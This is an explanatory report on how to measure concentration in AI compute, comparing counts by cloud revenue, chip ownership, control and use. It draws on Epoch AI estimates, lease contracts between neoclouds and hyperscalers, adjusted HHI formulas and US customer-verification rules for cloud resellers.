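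The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third. The second company is restricted because of its owner, and the third is restricted because of the second. This is true even though the listed company's financial interest in the third is only 50% × 50% = 25%. But the rule doesn't cover a company in which a listed firm holds 49% and makes all the decisions. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures ownership, which doesn't always match control.

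The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The government suspended it in November 2025 as part of an agreement with China, although Thompson Hine notes that the suspension covers all countries. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it until 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary of a listed company is not restricted just because of who owns it. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses a separate test, based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

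All of these thresholds apply to the customer. A cloud company can use them to identify who is funding an order, but they don't help decide whether to count a rented chip as the owner's or the tenant's.

### "Effective control" in the European cloud debate

European politicians and cloud companies use the term "effective control" to mean power over a cloud provider, not over a particular block of chips. They want to know whether a foreign company or government could give the provider orders, and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has made this question important.

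In March 2026, 25 chief executives of European cloud companies asked the European Commission to apply ownership and effective-control criteria to the cloud market, modelled on those of the European Defence Fund. The fund's rules define control as the ability to exercise decisive influence, directly or through intermediate companies, which is similar to the merger test. The chief executives also wanted to reserve part of public procurement for European providers and exclude any provider subject to foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders. France took a similar position, while the Nordic and Baltic countries and the Netherlands reportedly preferred to manage the risks without a strict European-only rule.

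In *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, Barczentewicz (2026) argues against the ownership approach. He wrote for the International Center for Law & Economics, which receives funding from companies on both sides of the question. His main objection is that Europe would shut itself out of capacity it can't replace. Only one of four providers that won a Commission contract for "sovereign" cloud services in April 2026 appears in the top three tiers of an industry ranking of AI clusters. His legal objection is that European ownership does not always put data out of reach of foreign authorities. In the Canadian case *King v. OVH*, a French cloud company faced an order to produce data it held in Europe.

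The first objection, about the cost of a control test, applies mainly to the most demanding AI work, as Barczentewicz accepts. The second applies more widely because it is about whether the test measures what its supporters care about. For example, a wholly European provider that does business in Canada may still have to obey a Canadian order.

In the same procurement, the Commission graded the bidders on a sovereignty scale. Three winners reached the level at which a company outside the EU can't block the service. The fourth relied on S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud, and received a lower grade. The higher grade is useful here because it concerns only the power to cut off the service, which a buyer can assess without deciding who controls the provider in every respect.

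The Commission's eventual proposal has four tiers, as described in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026). Requirements for European ownership and location are stricter where the work is more sensitive. For less sensitive work, the restrictions mainly concern where the data is kept. A provider could therefore qualify for less sensitive work but be too foreign for the rest.

### An HHI that allows for shared ownership

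Ownership tests generally give a yes or a no, but a company can own a fifth of its competitor. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a version of the HHI that takes such partial holdings into account:

adjusted HHI = HHI + Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ × sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ ÷ Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ), for all pairs where j ≠ k

Here j and k are competing firms with percentage market shares sⱼ and sₖ, and i is an owner of one or more of them. Owner i receives a fraction βᵢⱼ of firm j's profit and a fraction βᵢₖ of firm k's. Firm j's managers give weight γᵢⱼ to owner i's interests. The expression in brackets is the value they put on a dollar of firm k's profit, compared with a dollar of their own firm's. It is zero if the two firms have no owners in common, and one if they have the same owners with the same holdings.

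The formula comes from a standard model in which firms choose how much to supply and the market then sets the price. In that model, the average profit margin in the industry equals the HHI divided by the product of 10,000 and the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers react to price. O'Brien and Salop showed that the same relationship holds with the adjusted HHI when firms own parts of one another.

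Suppose a market has 100 units of compute. Company A owns 40, B owns 30, N owns 20 and M owns 10, so the ordinary HHI is 3,000. A now buys 20% of N. If A has no say in N's decisions, A's managers value N's profit at 20 cents on the dollar, N's managers ignore A's profit, and the formula adds 40 × 20 × 0.2 = 160 points. The result changes greatly with the say that A has:

| A's position in N | Points added | Adjusted HHI |
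|---|---|---|
| Owns 20%, no say in decisions | 160 | 3,160 |
| Owns 20%, with a say in proportion | 395 | 3,395 |
| Owns 20%, makes all the decisions | 4,160 | 7,160 |
| Owns 100% | 1,600 | 4,600 |

The third row follows from the model, even though it looks like a mistake. If A makes N cut its supply, A keeps the whole benefit of the higher price on its own units and bears only a fifth of N's losses. A therefore has more reason to restrict N's supply than if it owned all of N. Financial interest and the power to decide have different effects, which a simple ownership threshold can't separate.

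Critics of the index point out that the control weights γ are not observable, so researchers usually assume that they match voting shares. Critics also argue that the model may poorly describe industries in which firms compete on price. In 2017, Daniel O'Brien himself and Keith Waehrer warned that regressions of prices on the index could mislead, because market shares and prices both respond to changes in cost and demand.

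The best-known test of the formula concerns American airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that shared ownership by large investment funds had raised ticket prices by 3% to 7%. In 2022, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone attributed the correlation to the market-share part of the index, not the ownership part. The formula is mathematically valid within its model, but this dispute makes it a weak basis for predicting prices.

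The index has a more basic gap for AI compute, because it includes shareholdings but not rental contracts. If A rents three-quarters of N's chips for five years and owns no shares in N, every relevant β is zero and the adjusted HHI is still 3,000. The index also leaves out Nvidia's shares in neoclouds, because Nvidia mainly supplies those companies rather than competing with them.

### One market of 100 units, counted three ways

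Rental contracts make a bigger difference than small shareholdings. Suppose the same four owners hold no shares in one another. A reseller, R, sells 15 of A's units to its own customers, and A rents 15 of N's 20 units and sells them under its own name. A then sells 25 of its own units and 15 of N's, again a total of 40, while N sells only five itself.

Suppose R rents from A by the hour, so A can stop supplying it at any time, and A rents N's units under a long exclusive contract. If we count by control, then on FERC's reasoning R's 15 units and the 15 that A rents from N all count toward A's total.

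| | By seller | By owner | By control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| N | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| M | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| R | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| HHI | 2,850 | 3,000 | 4,050 |
| Equal-firm equivalent | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

A has 40 units in each of the first two columns, but not the same 40. The scores for sellers and owners are nearly equal because two large movements mostly cancel out. Only the last column shows that one company has the final say over more than half of the market.

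The FCC's convention would produce the middle column, because it would count R's customers as A's and the units A rents as N's. A merger authority could arrive at a fourth figure if it decided that A controls N because N depends on A for three-quarters of its business. It would then assign all 20 of N's units to A, including the five that A hasn't rented. With R's units also under A, the shares would be 60, 30 and 10, for an HHI of 4,600, the same as if A and N had fully merged.

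The control figure is only as good as the assumptions about the contracts. If R had reserved its 15 units under a long exclusive contract, R would decide who used them, and they would count as R's. If A rented from N by the hour, those units would go back to N. Each combination gives a different result:

| | A holds N's units on a long exclusive contract | A rents N's units by the hour |
|---|---|---|
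| R rents by the hour | 4,050 | 3,000 |
| R has a long exclusive contract | 2,850 | 2,250 |

The HHI by control can therefore range from 2,250 to 4,050 for the same chips, owners and sellers, depending on two contracts that an outsider will probably never see. Every figure is above the American threshold of 1,800, so a competition authority would call this market highly concentrated. In a less concentrated market, the contract terms could determine whether the HHI exceeded the threshold.

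They also matter for merger control. With R renting by the hour, A's exclusive contract with N raises the HHI by control from 3,000 to 4,050. A merger that added 1,050 points would be presumed illegal under the American guidelines, but authorities don't normally review an ordinary rental contract as a merger.

### Four powers that different companies can hold

In the example, the powers over a rented chip divide as follows:

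| Power | The 15 units that R resells for A | The 15 units that A rents from N |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing who the customer is | R | A |
| Cutting off use | R for one customer, A for all of R's use | A for one customer, N for all of A's use |
| Choosing the workload | R's customer | A's customer, or A itself |
| Setting the price to the customer | R, limited by A's wholesale price | A |

A rule that requires someone to identify the customer should use the test in the first row, and so should any estimate of how many companies the rule would cover. This favours the count by seller, which includes R even though R owns nothing and would disappear from a count by control.

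The owner is more useful for an emergency shutdown if it also operates the chips. But if A can't see R's customers, it may have to stop all their work to stop one customer's. The contract may also make N liable for cutting A off, so an operator might want a government order before acting.

Competition authorities mainly care about who can hold back supply or raise the price, and FERC's test fits that purpose best. Under this test, the Vineland chips count as Microsoft's for as long as Microsoft has the exclusive right to them. The chips Modal rents would still count as the hyperscaler's unless Modal had reserved them, which is sensible because an hourly customer can't keep capacity from others.

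The customer chooses the workload but appears in none of the three columns. If a single developer rented everything that A and R sold, it would be using 55 of the 100 units. Concentration among customers matters most for determining who could train the largest model. It can't be measured by counting owners or sellers, and it may be quite different from the concentration of supply.

An official who needs several of these powers doesn't have to choose one controller. The law could make R identify the customer, make A act on a shutdown order, and require both to tell the regulator about their contract, much as FERC asks electricity companies to declare who controls a plant. The same chip could then appear under two companies without distorting anything, because the aim would be to ensure that at least one responsible company could identify each large customer and at least one could stop it.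 The shares would have to add up to 100 only to calculate an HHI.

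## How concentrated AI compute is by revenue, ownership and use

How Meta and OpenAI rank against each other depends on whether we measure cloud revenue, ownership or use. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute but earns no cloud revenue because it has no cloud business. OpenAI owns almost no chips and earns about 1% of cloud revenue, but at the end of 2025 it may have used more compute than any other AI developer.

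On reasonable assumptions, all three counts give an HHI below the American threshold of 1,800. They differ mostly in which companies they show as large. None of them fully includes the rental contracts that link owners to users.

### Cloud revenue

Akimitsu's HHI of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure appears to include only three companies. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 29%, 20% and 13% of spending in the third quarter of 2025, and the squares of those shares add up to exactly that figure:

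29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

Synergy, a market research firm, updates these shares every quarter. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports Synergy's figures for the end of 2025, and CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports those for the first half of 2026. The latest figures are in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Sum of the three squares |
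|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| Q4 2025 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 1,421 |
| Q1 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 1,421 |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 1,409 |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |

The latest list also names 18 smaller companies, from Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each down to a dozen at about 1%. Including them adds 65 points to the HHI, bringing it to about 1,360. Some of the fall since the second quarter may be due to rounding, because an error of half a percentage point in each of the three largest shares would change the HHI by about 60 points. But Amazon has clearly lost market share, and newer companies have gained it, in a market that grew by 55% in a year.

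Cloud revenue is a poor proxy for how many AI chips a company has, because it covers much more than AI and leaves out the computing the company uses itself. Alphabet, Google's parent, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. The other half served Google's own research and products.

Prices also vary too much for revenue to be a reliable measure of compute. From October 2026, Google is to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those GPUs are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, so the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. For the capacity that Meta was renting at the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.20 to $1.50. Measured by revenue, SpaceX would therefore appear to supply at least three times as much compute as Meta's suppliers for the same number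 of H100-equivalents.

Measuring by revenue can also count the same compute twice. SpaceX and Anthropic both entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, with 3% and 2% of the market. Anthropic had agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. If it paid the full rate all quarter, it spent $3.75 billion, or about three-quarters of the $5 billion that a 3% share represents. Anthropic uses rented chips to run models for its own customers, whose payments presumably make up its 2%, so the same chips may have added to both companies' shares.

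### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

The best public figures on ownership come from Epoch AI, which estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Hardly any company publishes how many chips it owns, so Epoch AI works out how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have produced or sold, and then divides them among owners.

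Nvidia's chips are the hardest to assign to owners because Nvidia has the most varied customers. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements to investors. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI adds Meta separately because it isn't a cloud provider, bringing the five companies' share to nearly 60%. If Nvidia had already counted Meta in its figure, their share would be several percentage points lower.

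Nvidia doesn't name individual buyers, so Epoch AI divides its data-centre revenue among them using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. By these estimates, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of that revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

Epoch AI then checked the shares against the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips than in 2024, which is hard to believe of a company expanding rapidly in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It put Oracle, which analysts rarely cover, at 7% to 8%.

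A small correction converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. Hyperscalers reportedly pay 5% to 10% less per server than neoclouds do, so each of their dollars buys more than the average:

chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. When h is one half, they get 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

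The chips that hyperscalers design for themselves are easier to assign to an owner. Epoch AI credits all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the most compute, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these are TPUs, and counting only Nvidia chips would put Google behind both Microsoft and Meta. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design, which they make in far smaller numbers.

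An early version of the estimate put the five companies' share of the total at about two-thirds. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had not subtracted them from the "Other" category. This inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An error of that size would lower a 71% share to 68%, so it probably explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

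### Estimating CoreWeave's chips from its electricity

For CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, Epoch AI could work from the company's own filings. CoreWeave reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It had therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, nearly all of it for H100s and the similar H200s:

290 million watts ÷ 197,000 GPUs ≈ 1,472 watts per GPU

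In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts to 850 megawatts. The number of H100-equivalents this added depends on which chips CoreWeave bought, because newer chips draw more power but do far more computation per watt. If each H100 draws 1,472 watts, 490 megawatts would run about 333,000 of them. The same power would run only about 236,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but those would provide as much compute as nearly 600,000 H100s.

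Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, which gives an increase of 508,000 to 556,000 H100-equivalents. The installed total is then about 781,000. Including chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed raises the estimate to 852,000, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000.

That interval looks too narrow, because it doesn't allow for CoreWeave buying a different mix of chips from everyone else. CoreWeave is usually among the first to install each new Nvidia chip, so its true total may be somewhat higher. Still, two checks support the estimate. Renting out the installed chips at typical prices would have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Applying the ratio of compute to power at OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, gives 734,000 installed H100-equivalents,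 6% below the estimate.

### What the unlisted owners hide

Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately. Dozens of neoclouds may hold most of it. Many of these neoclouds are probably also part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that national governments promote but companies usually own. Sovereign AI brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla is one of the few other owners with a published figure. It told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training.

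Epoch AI also combines all Chinese owners into one category, with just over 5% of the world's compute. The category doesn't show whether one company owns all of that compute or fifty companies share it, although a single owner would add much more to an HHI.

The unlisted owners' total also includes chips that hyperscalers rent, such as Microsoft's at Vineland, because Epoch AI credits them to the neocloud.

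### The HHI by ownership

Google's 25% share contributes 625 points. If the other four hyperscalers divided their 46% equally, each would have 11.5%, and the five together would contribute:

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

Equal shares would give the lowest possible HHI contribution from the four companies, but their actual shares are less even. Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents are about 11.5% of a world total of 20 million. The size of Epoch AI's error over Oracle suggests that Oracle has about 5%. This leaves 29.5% for Microsoft and Amazon, and how they divide it has little effect on the HHI. The five companies contribute about 1,217 points if those two have equal shares and about 1,266 if Microsoft has twice as much as Amazon.

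The remaining 29% would add almost nothing if it were split among countless tiny firms, and 841 points (29²) if a single firm held it all. The true figure must be below that upper limit, because CoreWeave and xAI are separate companies. A more realistic limit uses Epoch AI's judgment that CoreWeave, which has about 4.3% of all AI compute, is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute. If no other company outside the five has more than 4.3%, the remainder can add at most about 121 points.

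| Who owns the other 29% | HHI if the four are equal | HHI if Microsoft has twice Amazon's share |
|---|---|---|
| Countless tiny firms | 1,154 | 1,266 |
| No firm larger than CoreWeave | at most 1,275 | at most 1,386 |
| One firm | 1,995 | 2,107 |

The HHI by ownership is therefore probably between 1,150 and 1,400, the equivalent of seven to nine equal firms. The largest uncertainty is Google's share. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's total is 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100-equivalents, or about 21% to 29% of 20 million, so Google could contribute about 450 to 860 points. Even at the top of that range, the HHI would stay below 1,800 unless one firm held most of the remainder.

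This is close to the current revenue figure of about 1,360, but largely by coincidence. Amazon is the largest company by revenue, Google is the largest by ownership, and Meta appears only in the ownership count.

The ownership figures are also nearly a year old. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its 71% estimate because the data were not final, and it has not published a later share for the five. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the industry will add more compute in 2026 than existed at the end of 2025.

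It isn't clear whether ownership has become more concentrated since then. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers, whose share fell to slightly over half. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, half as many as Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

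Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs, so Google won't own all of the year's production. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to end up with 10% to 20% of it, which would make Anthropic a substantial owner for the first time. The rule of crediting every TPU to Google will therefore no longer work.

Epoch AI has also begun to use customs records to estimate where chips are. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which gives an HHI by country of at least 5,284. Because these figures are based on location, the US share includes foreign-owned compute in the country and excludes what American companies have built abroad.

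### Compute by user

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers had available in December 2025, both for research and for running finished models. These estimates are still the latest in the series, whose documentation first came out on 3 September. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired in 2026.

The shares below use a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This total is lower than the 20 million used for ownership because Epoch AI assumes that chips start work about three months after they are sold.

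| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | HHI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% | 15 |

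The five developers used about 38% of all operating compute and contribute about 325 points. That contribution would be about 680 points if every estimate were at the top of its interval and about 155 if every estimate were at the bottom. Installation time matters nearly as much. If chips take six months to start operating, the world total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' contribution rises to about 580 points.

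The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI has published its total power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to chips much as it did for CoreWeave. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% less than the estimate from power capacity. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which at least makes the figure plausible.

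The estimate for Google DeepMind has the widest interval because it multiplies several uncertain numbers:

4.98 million owned × 69% operating × 46% used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

Google has disclosed how it divides its compute between its cloud business and everything else, but not how much of either part serves DeepMind's models. Epoch AI says that estimating this involves "significant guesswork", and says much the same about Meta.

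There is also no agreed rule for who counts as the user of compute when one company runs another's model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. Epoch AI leaves the compute used for this out of OpenAI's total, but includes the equivalent compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. Including the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

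Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts laboratories or whole companies. Google and Meta also use much AI compute to choose advertisements and posts, which the table excludes because the work isn't frontier AI. A competition authority would normally count the whole company. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google as a whole used about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and Meta about 1.8 million. If these figures replace those for the two laboratories, the five contribute about 525 points instead of 325.

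The other 62% of use is largely unknown. If a single user accounted for all of it, that would add about 3,800 points to the HHI, an absurd case, though the published data don't rule it out. If no other user was larger than OpenAI, the total HHI would be at most about 970. That assumption seems reasonable for AI developers, but less so for Microsoft and Amazon, whose internal use Epoch AI hasn't estimated.

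Use was therefore probably less concentrated than ownership at the end of 2025, but it could quickly become more concentrated. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's is growing even faster, while the world's total has roughly tripled each year. If the two companies together started with 20% of the total and kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. An equal split of that share would alone give an HHI of 3,200. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the two companies would probably run short of money or chips first.

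### How a lease changes the HHI

The effect of moving leased chips from the owner's share to the tenant's depends on the sizes of the two companies. Suppose the owner has a share of a, the tenant has b, and the lease covers x percentage points of the market. The change is:

change in HHI = (a − x)² + (b + x)² − a² − b² = 2x × (b − a + x)

The HHI rises when a small owner leases to a large tenant, and normally falls when a large owner leases to a small one. AI compute has many leases of both kinds. Neoclouds lease to hyperscalers, and hyperscalers lease to AI developers that own almost no compute.

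CoreWeave is the clearest example of the first kind. Its filings show that one customer, which Epoch AI thinks is almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of its revenue in 2025. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026), a survey of six such companies, puts Microsoft's share at about 67% that year. The largest customer's share fell to 45% in the first quarter of 2026. A second customer, probably OpenAI, provided 20%, and no other customer provided more than 10%.

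An HHI calculated for CoreWeave's customers would have been at least 5,184 in 2025 and between about 2,425 and 2,750 in early 2026. It fell even though the largest customer paid slightly more, an average of about $920 million a quarter in 2025 and about $950 million in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue from all other customers roughly tripled over the same period, from about $360 million a quarter to nearly $1.2 billion.

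If Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue matches its share of the chips, Microsoft had the use of 380,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.9% to 3.1% of the world total. Counting them as Microsoft's would raise the HHI by about 50 to 115 points, depending mainly on Microsoft's own share. This adjustment would be right under FERC's test if Microsoft's contract lets it decide who uses the chips.

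Counting Amazon's Indiana campus as Anthropic's would have the opposite effect, lowering the HHI by roughly 35 to 60 points. The campus had 470,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.35% of the world total, and Amazon reportedly built it for Anthropic, which owned almost no compute. Correcting the ownership figures only for neoclouds would therefore suggest that they understate concentration, and correcting only for AI developers would suggest that they overstate it.

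### Microsoft's and Meta's contracts with neoclouds

Hyperscalers have since rented much more from neoclouds. Microsoft's contract with Nebius for the Vineland site reportedly covers more than 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The first of nine batches went into service in November 2025, so a count for the end of that year should include only part of that capacity.

Microsoft has also contracted with Nscale, a British neocloud that plans to install about 190,000 GB300s for it in Texas, Norway, Britain and Portugal. Deliveries to the Texas site were due to begin in the third quarter of 2026. The chips that Nebius and Nscale plan to install for Microsoft would total about 740,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as CoreWeave's entire fleet at the end of 2025. A count by owner would place all of them outside the five hyperscalers. Microsoft's position in Texas is unusually strong for a tenant, because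 it may take over Nscale's lease on the building within 30 days if Nscale becomes insolvent.

Meta agreed in 2025 to rent capacity from Nebius for about $3 billion over five years, and in March 2026 the two companies agreed a second deal worth up to $27 billion. Only $12 billion of the second deal is for capacity dedicated to Meta, with deliveries from early 2027. The other $15 billion is an option linked to capacity that Nebius hasn't sold to anyone else. Assigning the full $27 billion to Meta would credit it with chips that other customers may end up using.

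Even Nvidia, which makes the chips, has agreed to rent back 18,000 of its GPUs from the neocloud Lambda for $1.5 billion. Lambda owns them and Nvidia uses them, so a list that described them as Nvidia's would be accurate for use but not for ownership.

### SpaceX as a landlord to its competitors

Until 2026, xAI was easy to classify because it owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX now rents out a large part of that compute. Anthropic leases Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and also rents part of the larger Colossus 2. Google's contract covers a similar additional amount of compute, and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, pays $150 million a month for a smaller share.

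SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Colossus 1 and the Google contract alone account for about 40% of that, so counting compute by owner would now considerably overstate how much SpaceX's own AI lab can use.

The deals also make the tenants' positions harder to describe. Google owns more AI compute than any other company and rents some of it to Anthropic, and both companies rent compute from SpaceX. Google may want SpaceX's GPUs for its own researchers or for cloud customers. If a customer rents them, counting them as Google's instead of SpaceX's still wouldn't identify the user.

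### Counting leased chips once

Companies on both sides of a lease tend to describe the same chips as their capacity. If CoreWeave owns a chip, Microsoft rents it and OpenAI uses it, adding up the three companies' announcements would count it three times. The way to avoid this is to subtract every lease from the owner before adding it to the tenant:

compute available to a company = compute it owns − compute it leases out + compute it leases in

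Each lease is subtracted once and added once, so the world total stays the same. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids double counting more simply, by counting Nvidia GPUs under their owner or operator and showing the capacity that AI developers have contracted for in a separate chart. Adding Epoch AI's two datasets together would also double count, because almost all of the nearly 3 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025 are already in the hyperscalers' and neoclouds' totals.

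Dates cause a similar problem, because a contract announced in 2026 may cover chips that won't arrive until 2027. Subtracting all of that contract's chips from the owner's 2025 fleet could even give a negative number.

### The missing data on contracts and resale

Calculating a proper HHI by control would require a table of how much compute each tenant rents from each owner, and nobody has published one. Filings usually state contracts in dollars, and converting dollars to chips is unreliable when prices differ threefold. Filings also tend to omit customers' names. CoreWeave's, for example, refer to its largest customer as "Customer A".

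The terms that FERC's test depends on, such as exclusive use, are mostly secret too. Outsiders rarely know when the tenant's access to each batch of chips starts and ends.

Resale is the largest gap in the public data. Microsoft resells some of the capacity it gets from neoclouds, but it has not said how much or to whom. Google doesn't report the chips that outside cloud customers rent separately from those that run its own Gemini models for businesses. Smaller resellers such as Modal may name their suppliers but not say how much they buy. Declarations like those FERC requires could fill part of this gap if they also covered subletting.

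## Whether customer checks reach through resellers

A cloud company that sells to a reseller usually knows the reseller's name and how many chips it uses, but not who the reseller's customers are. The reseller has their names only if it has asked for them. A know-your-customer rule can therefore cover these customers only if the reseller is required to check them and someone with authority over the reseller enforces that requirement.

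The US government has tried two ways to extend customer checks to resellers' customers. A January 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers' checks, but the government does not appear to have issued a final version. The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is instead tied to the chips, and applies to data centres in any country.

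### The 2024 proposal and foreign resellers

The proposal began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American providers of infrastructure as a service verify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the 2024 proposal that attackers could rent American servers, use them and quickly switch to others. If they had rented through a foreign reseller that didn't track identities, investigators with a legal order might find that nobody had the attacker's name.

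The department received 21 comments when it first asked for them in September 2021. It learned that providers collected no standard set of information before opening an account, although most asked for an email address and a payment method. Some commenters thought identity checks would fail because experienced attackers would know how to avoid them.

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added requirements for foreign resellers to check their customers and for reports on foreign customers that trained large AI models. The 2024 proposal covered both orders. It would mainly have required providers to run a customer identification programme, verifying foreign customers' identities when they opened an account and while they kept it. Providers could have adapted the programme to their size and the risks of their products. American resellers would have had the same duty, so a start-up that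 resold access to a hyperscaler's chips would have had to check its own foreign customers if its service counted as infrastructure.

Foreign resellers were harder to cover because the department can't easily supervise a small company in, say, Singapore. The proposal would therefore have required the reseller's American supplier to ensure that the reseller verified its customers to a minimum standard. The supplier would also have had to stop the reseller from selling its service unless the reseller reported to it every foreign customer that used the service to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The supplier would then have passed these reports to the department.

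Suppose an American hyperscaler sells capacity to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it to a developer in a third country. The proposal would have changed what each of them knew, and what the government knew:

| | Without the proposal | With the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | The reseller's account details and total use | Also the reseller's verified identity, and the developer's if the reseller reports a large training run |
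| Reseller | Whatever it chooses to ask the developer | The developer's verified identity |
| Commerce Department | Nothing, unless it investigates | The developer's identity, if the reseller reports a large training run |

For ordinary work, the developer's identity would have stayed in the reseller's records, where investigators could ask for it. This division is sensible because the hyperscaler doesn't need to know every small customer's name. The reseller is also better able to carry out the duty, because it bills the developer and so knows who the developer is and how much it uses.

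A reseller has little reason to report on its customers well. Reporting a large training run would mean naming its best customer to a supplier that might like to sell to that customer directly. The supplier would also have no easy way to notice a missing report. It could see that someone was using the reseller's account for what looked like training, but the reseller could say this was the work of several small customers.

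The proposal's definition of a foreign reseller also leaves a gap when capacity is resold more than once. It covers a foreign person who has an account with an American provider and uses it to supply third parties. If the reseller in Singapore sells to another reseller in Jakarta, the Jakarta company's account is with the Singapore company, not with an American provider. Read literally, the proposal would require the Singapore company to verify the Jakarta company, but would not require anyone to verify the Jakarta company's customers. The 2021 order had asked for ways to verify sub-lessees, so the department had grounds to go further.

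After an investigation, the department could have restricted or prohibited accounts with American providers for resellers that repeatedly supplied attackers. It could also have restricted accounts for all customers from a country where many people offered or obtained American services for cyberattacks. The threat of such restrictions might have persuaded a government to supervise its local resellers, but imposing them would also have penalised honest customers there.

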